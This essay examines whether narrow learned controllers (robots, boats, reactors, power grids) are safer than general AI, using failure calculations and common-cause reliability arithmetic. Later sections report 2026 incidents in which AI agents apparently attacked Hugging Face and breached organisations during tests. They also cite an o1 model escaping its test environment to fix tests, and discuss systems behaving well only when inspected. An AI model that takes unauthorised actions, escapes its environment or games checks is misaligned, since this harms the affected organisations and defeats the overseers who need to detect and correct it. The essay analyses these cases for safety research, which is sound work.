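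The network learned in one simulator and had to pass tests in a second before going on the water. The second simulator's water physics was written independently, so the tests would reveal a controller that had only exploited quirks of the first. Batista and colleagues then ran matching tests in the second simulator and in the field under 14 kinds of disturbance. The boat came within centimetres of its targets, and the controller performed well overall. The main cause of poorer performance was an inaccurate model of the thrusters.

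Such an error can arise from the way thrusters are measured. The team held each command constant and recorded the force. This *bollard-pull* test measures the force a thruster eventually reaches but not how long it takes to reach it. When the team examined the signals going to the motors, they found that the boat's electronics limited how fast a command could change.

A limit of this kind can make a boat turn too far. Suppose the boat is turning at a rate ω with its thrusters at full power into the turn, and the controller orders full power the other way. If the thrusters can change the turning rate by α per second and reverse at once, the boat stops turning after an angle of ω²/(2α), ignoring drag. If reversing takes T seconds at a steady rate, the boat turns through an additional

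ωT + αT²/6.

With ω at 0.5 radians per second, α at 0.5 radians per second squared and T at one second, the boat turns 0.83 radians (48 degrees) before stopping, instead of 0.25 radians (14 degrees). A network trained without the limit would start its corrections too late. On open water, the boat would visibly overshoot and turn back each time, which would use extra energy but do no harm.

### Plants that take minutes

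Many industrial processes leave even more time. The level of liquid in a tank follows the same equation as the cart on its rail, because a valve sets how fast the level changes. If the controller removes a tenth of the error per minute, k is 0.1 per minute and the loop stays stable for delays up to 1.57/0.1, or almost 16 minutes. In that time, an operator could notice a problem, discuss it and close the valve by hand.

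The evidence for the best-known trial in a chemical plant is also a company claim. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, and the chemical company JSR announced in 2022 that a learned controller had run a distillation column for 35 days (840 hours). Even if nothing went wrong, that is too short to rule out a failure rate of one in 280 hours.

Cooling is another use, and Tracey and colleagues mention data centres as a place where reinforcement learning already controls real equipment. Suppose a data centre produces 1 megawatt of heat and has 10 cubic metres of chilled water in its pipes and tanks. If the chillers stop while the pumps keep running, the water warms by one degree every 42 seconds. It takes seven minutes to warm by ten degrees, which is long enough for an ordinary thermostat to start a backup chiller. The more likely failure is that the controller cools too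 much, which keeps every temperature within its limits but wastes electricity, and operators can see this only in the energy bill.

Slow plants can still have sharp thresholds. Suppose a chemical reactor at 80 °C produces 100 kilowatts of heat, and its output doubles with every ten degrees of warming. Its cooling jacket, at 70 °C, removes 10 kilowatts for each degree of difference, which balances the heat produced. At 85 °C the reaction produces 141 kilowatts and the jacket removes 150, so the reactor cools down again by itself. At 90 °C both figures are 200 kilowatts. At 95 °C the reaction produces 283 kilowatts and the jacket removes only 250, so the temperature rises faster and faster. A learned controller that let the reactor drift to 89 °C would appear to have done no harm, because the reactor could still recover unaided, but at 91 °C it could not.

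## What the record implies for narrow AI as a substitute for general AI

The substitution argument assumes that people can see when a narrow system fails, contain the harm and learn from it. Abrupt and silent failures weaken some of these assumptions more than others. For example, an operator would have time to turn up the cooling before the reactor reached 90 °C, but would recognize 89 °C as a failure only if they knew about that threshold.

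A learned reactor controller that fails without warning may still be safer than a general AI running the same reactor, because the general AI could do the same harm there and perhaps more elsewhere. Examples of abrupt failure therefore don't refute the argument for using narrow AI instead of general AI on their own, but they do affect which jobs people can safely give to a narrow system.

### When people see the failure

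Sometimes people see a failure before it does harm, as when the K1 humanoid's legs shook while it hung from a safety belt. When a racing drone hits a gate, everyone sees it at once, but the crash may be the first sign of a problem. A quadrotor can fly accurately while its motors overheat, so the problem can go unnoticed until someone measures the current.

Monitoring can prevent harm only if the warning comes early enough to act on. People seldom have enough time to respond when fast machines fail. They have about a second when a humanoid topples and a few milliseconds when a plasma becomes unstable, so only an automatic monitor can use the warning. In a slow process plant, a person often has time to act.

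Engineers can correct a controller after a fall that nobody foresaw, provided the damage is tolerable. The argument for using narrow AI in place of general AI therefore depends only on people noticing a crash when the controller is on a test bench, but at a chemical plant it depends on their getting a warning before the harm occurs.

Damage that shows only on inspection is compatible with the argument if someone knows that the part needs inspecting and inspects it often enough. Suppose a crack in a gear takes 200 hours of running to grow from detectable to dangerous, and each inspection has an 80% chance of detecting it. Inspecting every 200 hours misses one crack in five. Inspecting every 50 hours gives four chances to detect each crack, and if the misses are independent, all four inspections miss only 0.16% of cracks (0.2⁴).

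People can also see a failure without understanding it. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), Missy Cummings, an automation expert who advised the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes "phantom braking", in which a car suddenly brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, the agency had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models. The cause was still unknown when Cummings wrote, so engineers had no clear fault to correct.

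In another of her cases, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and it rejected laser readings that had detected the bus correctly. The car's data contained a warning, but no person could see it. Both cases involve recognising the surroundings, so they are weaker evidence about controllers that balance or steer a machine.

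### What sets the size of the harm

A 35-kilogram G1 robot releases about 230 joules when it falls. Now take a network with a single output, which sets a valve on a tank holding ten tonnes of propane. Burning a kilogram of propane releases about 46 megajoules, so the tank contains

10,000 × 46 = 460,000 megajoules,

about two billion times the energy of the robot's fall. A real accident would probably release only part of this as a fire or explosion, but even a thousandth of it would be far more dangerous than a falling robot.

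The valve controller is narrower than the robot's controller, since it moves one valve rather than 23 joints. Its narrowness doesn't make the harm from a failure small, because the harm depends on the energy and materials in the plant and on who is nearby.

Defenders of narrow AI can reply that the plant's limits bound the harm only because the controller is narrow. An engineer can calculate the worst case for the valve in advance, just as they can calculate the reach of the KUKA arm, but they can't do this for an agent that runs programs on other computers. This seems right insofar as narrowness makes the worst case calculable, but the calculation may show that the worst case is unacceptable.

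Aguirre accepts a similar point about knowledge. He would generally regulate AI by how capable and general it is, but he suggests stricter scrutiny for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and takes no actions. People could use its answers to do great harm, even though the system contains no dangerous energy.

Engineers can also make the mistake of calculating the worst case for too small a system. Nancy Leveson, an MIT aeronautics professor who has worked on the safety of complex systems for about 40 years, argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) that accidents often come from interactions between components that all work as specified. In one of her examples, the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced a brief, normal signal as they unfolded. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines.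 The spacecraft crashed although neither the legs nor the software had malfunctioned.

In another of Leveson's examples, a navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front of him during a planned test and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. An engineer who had calculated a bound on the possible harm from the dummy alone would have been badly wrong. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applies Leveson's work to AI, adds that safety depends on the people and institutions around a system.

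The plant's physical design can provide some of the protection. Leveson attributes the absence of accidental nuclear detonations to physical isolation and simple mechanical safeguards, among other things. On the propane tank, a mechanical relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever the network commands, and a smaller tank limits the harm by holding less fuel. Such measures reduce the harm from any controller, including a general AI, so they don't favour narrow AI. But a general AI with other tools might find a way around some of them, which the valve controller could not do.

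### Ten thousand machines running the same controller

The bound also has to cover every machine that could fail at the same time. In a hypothetical fleet, 10,000 machines run identical copies of a controller all year. Each fails on average once in a million hours, the rate Tegmark mentioned as a model for approving AI.

If the faults are independent, the fleet has about 88 failures a year, or one every four days. Three machines would fail within the same clock hour about once in 700 years. Technicians could repair each machine, find the cause and improve the other machines.

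Now suppose that all failures come from a single condition that affects every machine simultaneously. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Each machine still fails once in a million hours on average, but the pattern is completely different:

| | Independent faults | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures in the fleet | 88 a year | 88 a year |
| What the operator experiences | One failure about every four days | All 10,000 fail together about once in 114 years |
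| Failure-free operation needed to show the rate at 95% confidence | 12.5 days | 342 years |

The last row differs because showing that a failure occurs no more than once per million hours takes about three million hours without one. A fleet of 10,000 machines accumulates those hours in 300 hours if faults are independent, but if the faults share a trigger, all the machines are exposed to the same conditions and an hour of fleet operation counts as only one hour. After a year without an incident, the true rate of such events could still be as high as three a year.

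In practice, some failures would have a shared cause and others would not. If only 1% of each machine's failures had the shared cause, the fleet would fail together about once in 11,400 years, which might be acceptable. But nobody can learn this percentage by watching the fleet for a few years.

Learned controllers seem prone to shared faults because every copy has the same weights and responds to the same readings in the same way. Differences in wear, load and surroundings help keep the machines' readings different, but a faulty update, a corrupted settings file or an unusually cold night could affect them all.

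In a small incident of this kind, 20 of Cruise's cars lost their connection to the company's remote operations centre and caused a massive traffic jam, according to IEEE Spectrum. Stopping is normally the safe state for a car, but 20 stopped cars can block a street, and even one can block a fire engine.

A second computer running the same network would not help, because both would issue the same wrong command. Leveson and Thomas (2023) warn more generally in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems* that redundancy is of limited use for software. A fallback with a different design, like the older control laws on the Boeing 777, is less likely to share the fault.

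How much worse simultaneous failures are than separate ones depends on the system being controlled. If 10,000 G1 robots fell at once, they would release 2.3 megajoules, about what a 2-kilowatt kettle uses in 19 minutes. They could injure many people, but the total harm would be roughly the sum of 10,000 separate falls.

A power grid is different. Suppose each controller runs a large battery that feeds 150 kilowatts into a 50-hertz grid. Losing one battery makes no noticeable difference. Losing all 10,000 removes 1,500 megawatts, and the grid's generators slow down because they now have to deliver more power than they receive. The frequency initially falls at a rate of

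50 × lost power / (2 × E) hertz per second,

where E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. If E is 150 gigajoules, the rate is 0.25 hertz per second. Without any response, the frequency would drop to 49 hertz in four seconds. At about that level, automatic equipment on European grids starts disconnecting customers to prevent a wider collapse.

Grids keep fast reserves for sudden losses. A 2,000-megawatt reserve could cover this loss if it responded quickly enough, but a 1,000-megawatt reserve could not. The grid might therefore lose a few thousand batteries with no effect on customers, then black out whole districts if a few thousand more failed. This is an abrupt failure even if each battery switches itself off and does no damage.

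Operators can reduce the risk by updating 100 machines first. If the update contains the fault, the grid loses 15 megawatts instead of 1,500. But staggered updates don't protect against a cold night or a fault that appears on a particular date. General AI has the same weakness, since many copies of one model can share a fault. Common-cause failure therefore makes narrow AI less safe than you would expect from its single-machine record, but it doesn't make general AI the better choice.

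### Trial and error when the first failure is too costly

Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* reports the view of Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford aeronautics professor, that flying became very safe through gradual improvements that involved risk-taking and repeated testing. Accidents were often fatal, but each was limited to one aircraft or a few, so the industry survived to use what it learned from them. An operator whose first failure could destroy a town can't learn by trial and error in this way.

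The usual alternative is to make the mistakes at a smaller scale. This is reasonable for tokamaks, because a disruption at low current releases much less energy, but a small chemical reactor can make the full-size one look safer than it is.

The reactor from the previous section produces 100 kilowatts of heat at 80 °C, and its output doubles with every ten degrees of warming. Its cooling jacket removes 10 kilowatts for each degree it is cooler than the reactor. A pilot reactor a tenth as long, wide and high has a thousandth of the volume, so it produces 100 watts at 80 °C. But it has a hundredth of the cooling surface, so its jacket removes 100 watts per degree and needs to be only one degree cooler than the reactor to balance the heat.

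If the pilot then warms by x degrees, it produces

100 × 2^(x/10) watts,

while the jacket removes

100 × (x + 1) watts.

The pilot's jacket removes more heat than the reaction produces until the temperature has risen by about 59 degrees, so the pilot can recover by itself from any smaller rise. The full-size reactor can do so only up to 10 degrees. A controller that occasionally let the temperature rise by 20 degrees could pass hundreds of trials on the pilot and cause a runaway on its first day at the real plant. Chemical engineers allow for this effect, but a network trained on the pilot would not. The pilot has the same role here as the simulator in sim-to-real transfer, and the same kind of mismatch with the real system.

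Collecting more data doesn't fully solve the problem. Dietterich (2025) points out that the guarantees of learning theory hold only for situations drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If the real system operates where training data is sparse, the error can be arbitrarily large. He recommends deliberately collecting data to cover all scenarios. A robot may fall a few more times while this data is collected, but the most valuable data for a reactor would come from close to a runaway, where the owner will not let anyone experiment.

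Correcting a controller also makes its earlier record less useful. A network may have run for three million hours without a failure, but if engineers retrain it to fix a minor fault, those hours are evidence about the old network, not the new one. Frequent updates may still be necessary, since Cummings argues that driving systems need continual maintenance because vehicles and roads change. A fleet of 10,000 machines updated monthly would collect about 7.3 million machine-hours per version, which is useful evidence about independent faults, but for a trigger shared by all the machines it would cover only the 730 hours in a month.

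The premise that failures can be corrected by trial therefore holds where crashes are tolerable, or where an inexpensive model behaves like the real plant. Elsewhere, the protection has to work the first time, which requires something like a fallback controller with an accurate model of the plant.

### The absence of concealment

The strongest reply from defenders of narrow AI is that a narrow controller has no aims outside its task and doesn't conceal its faults, so engineers can trust their inspections of it even if it fails abruptly.

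Karnofsky gave an early version of this argument for tool AI. Gwern Branwen, who disagrees with him, quotes it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps has no reason to "trick" its user because it isn't trying to maximise anything. This reasoning doesn't apply to a learned controller, which was trained to maximise a score.

A better reason to expect no concealment is that a typical walking controller's inputs contain no information about whether an engineer is about to inspect the gearbox, and its training did not reward passing inspections. Defenders can therefore base their case on the controller's narrow inputs, outputs and training, without claiming that it has no goal.

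The calculation for cracked gears raises 0.2 to the fourth power, which assumes that each inspection is a new chance to find the crack. Inspecting a gear doesn't change how it looks, but if a system behaved well whenever it detected a test, four inspections might reveal no more than one. With a fixed network and complete logs, engineers can also replay the sensor readings from a failure and reproduce the commands.

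Training can still produce something that resembles concealment. Suppose a robot's motors overheat, and engineers add the reading from a knee sensor to the training score. The network may learn to spare the knees by working the hips harder, where there is no sensor. The knee sensor then no longer alerts engineers to the overheating, although the network has no intention of hiding it. Engineers can guard against this by keeping some measurements out of training and using them only for inspection.

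Safety engineers have other objections. Nothing in the Mars Polar Lander's software was hidden, but the spacecraft still crashed. Leveson would prohibit AI in nuclear command systems because engineers can't establish enough trust in it, now or in the foreseeable future. Her conclusion is about systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic, so it doesn't cover a robot on a test bench. But her reason applies to any plant whose safety depends on the learned component itself.

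Cummings argues that self-driving cars have moved the human error in accidents from the driver to the people who write the software. Such errors can stay latent until the right conditions occur, even if no one and nothing is concealing them, and the many ways a learned system can fail are extremely hard to predict.

As these objections show, the absence of concealment can't make a dangerous plant safe, but it can still be a separate reason to prefer narrow AI. A robot that falls in half a second is no more deceptive than one that slowly loses its balance. Engineers who install monitors, inspections and fallback controllers can also assume that the controller will not work against them.

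### Detection delays with general-purpose agents

In some 2026 incidents, developers of general-purpose agents were slow to recognise what their agents had done. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

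OpenAI took seven to nine days to recognise its agents' part in the attack. The dates don't show when Anthropic first knew. Two incidents are too few to show how often such delays occur.

Failures in narrow AI systems aren't always noticed sooner than failures in general ones. People notice a robot's fall immediately, but a fall is easier to recognise than an unauthorised action, which requires someone to establish who acted and what they were allowed to do. Wear in a gearbox can go unnoticed for much longer than nine days.

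The clearer difference is how far harm can spread during the delay. If a gearbox wears for nine days, the damage is roughly the rate of wear multiplied by the time, and it affects one robot. An agent with access to other computers may be able to do harm elsewhere, so nobody can calculate a limit on the damage from a list of what one plant contains.

The delays don't show that the agents concealed anything, since the companies may have been slow to check. The incidents also don't support the claim that general AI permits only one test run. That claim is about superintelligence, and in these cases the companies found out what had happened and could still respond. The premise that general AI lacks the safety properties of narrow AI is therefore only partly right for current systems. Their failures can be harder to recognise, and the limits of those failures harder to calculate, but people can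 still correct the systems.

### From tools to agents

Even if narrow tools are safer, people may not keep using them. Branwen argues that agents will replace tools because agents are more profitable and more capable.

Branwen's economic argument uses *Amdahl's law*, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one part of it. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes to decide, even an infinitely fast program could only double the speed. Trading firms therefore have a strong reason to remove the supervisor. Without one, people may be unable to find a problem before the losses mount. Branwen thinks this helps explain the large losses at the firm Knight Capital.

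The pressure is even stronger for a legged robot, because nobody can approve fifty commands a second. These machines have therefore already gone through the change from tool to agent that Branwen predicts.

Branwen also argues that an agent can always match a tool, given enough data, because it can choose to do nothing except answer questions. This may be true of performance, since having more possible actions never lowers the best possible score. But an agent is harder to check, because more possible actions make the worst outcome harder to rule out. A valve with ten settings gives engineers ten possible commands to check in each situation, while 23 joints with ten settings each give 10²³.

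A narrow agent could also become more general. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs become more driven and more like agents as training makes them more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This evidence comes from language models, and the hardware record contains nothing comparable. No researchers who improved a walking controller reported that it had acquired aims outside the task.

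The pressure to make robots more general is more likely to come from customers. Most people would rather tell a robot to clear the table than specify a path for each joint. A manufacturer could offer this by having a general-purpose model choose the goals and a narrow controller move the limbs. The controller would still have no means of concealing its faults, but the robot as a whole might.

Aguirre also recommends combining components, but only if people can monitor and understand how the parts work together and no single part comes close to general AI. He admits that this boundary is hard to keep, because pushing hard to increase autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two.

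### Which versions of the argument hold

The argument for using narrow AI in place of general AI does not hold if it relies on narrow systems failing gracefully. The same drone controller design flew slightly less accurately when one property was wrong by 30% and failed when another was wrong by the same percentage. Knowing that a system is narrow isn't enough to predict which will happen.

The record is consistent with Yampolskiy's claim that narrow systems usually fail within a limited task, but those failures may still be intolerable. Judging this requires calculating the worst harm the controlled equipment can do, including through other machines connected to it and other copies of the controller. For a small robot behind a fence, that harm may be acceptable without much further protection. For a chemical plant or a grid, relying on narrow AI is justified only if there is an independent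 safety system that works the first time it is needed.

Tegmark's version of the argument largely holds because he asks for safety standards and doesn't promise gentle failures. However, a limit on failures per machine-hour would treat 88 separate faults a year the same as one event every 114 years that stops 10,000 machines. His standards would need a separate limit on simultaneous failures.

Aguirre's version needs the least change, since he already asks for a failure probability and a reason to believe it. For a learned controller, a tested fallback may be a better reason than the controller's own record. But his description of narrow AI as predictable is too strong, because the valve controller can only move the valve but may still move it at the wrong moment.

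The argument for narrow AI based on the absence of concealment still holds despite the evidence of abrupt failure, as long as the system's inputs, outputs and training remain narrow. It supports using narrow controllers with suitable safeguards, but does not justify omitting them.

The hardware record provides little evidence about the remaining premise, that narrow AI can provide most of the benefits people want. Driving suggests that narrowness can itself cause failures. A person who knows that articulated buses are unusually long can use that knowledge without having practised driving behind one. Aguirre acknowledges that narrow systems may have such weaknesses in unusual cases. He expects some developers to spend perhaps half their computing budget on general training and the rest on a narrower range of tasks. A car trained this way might handle the bus better, but engineers would find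 it harder to list everything its software could do.
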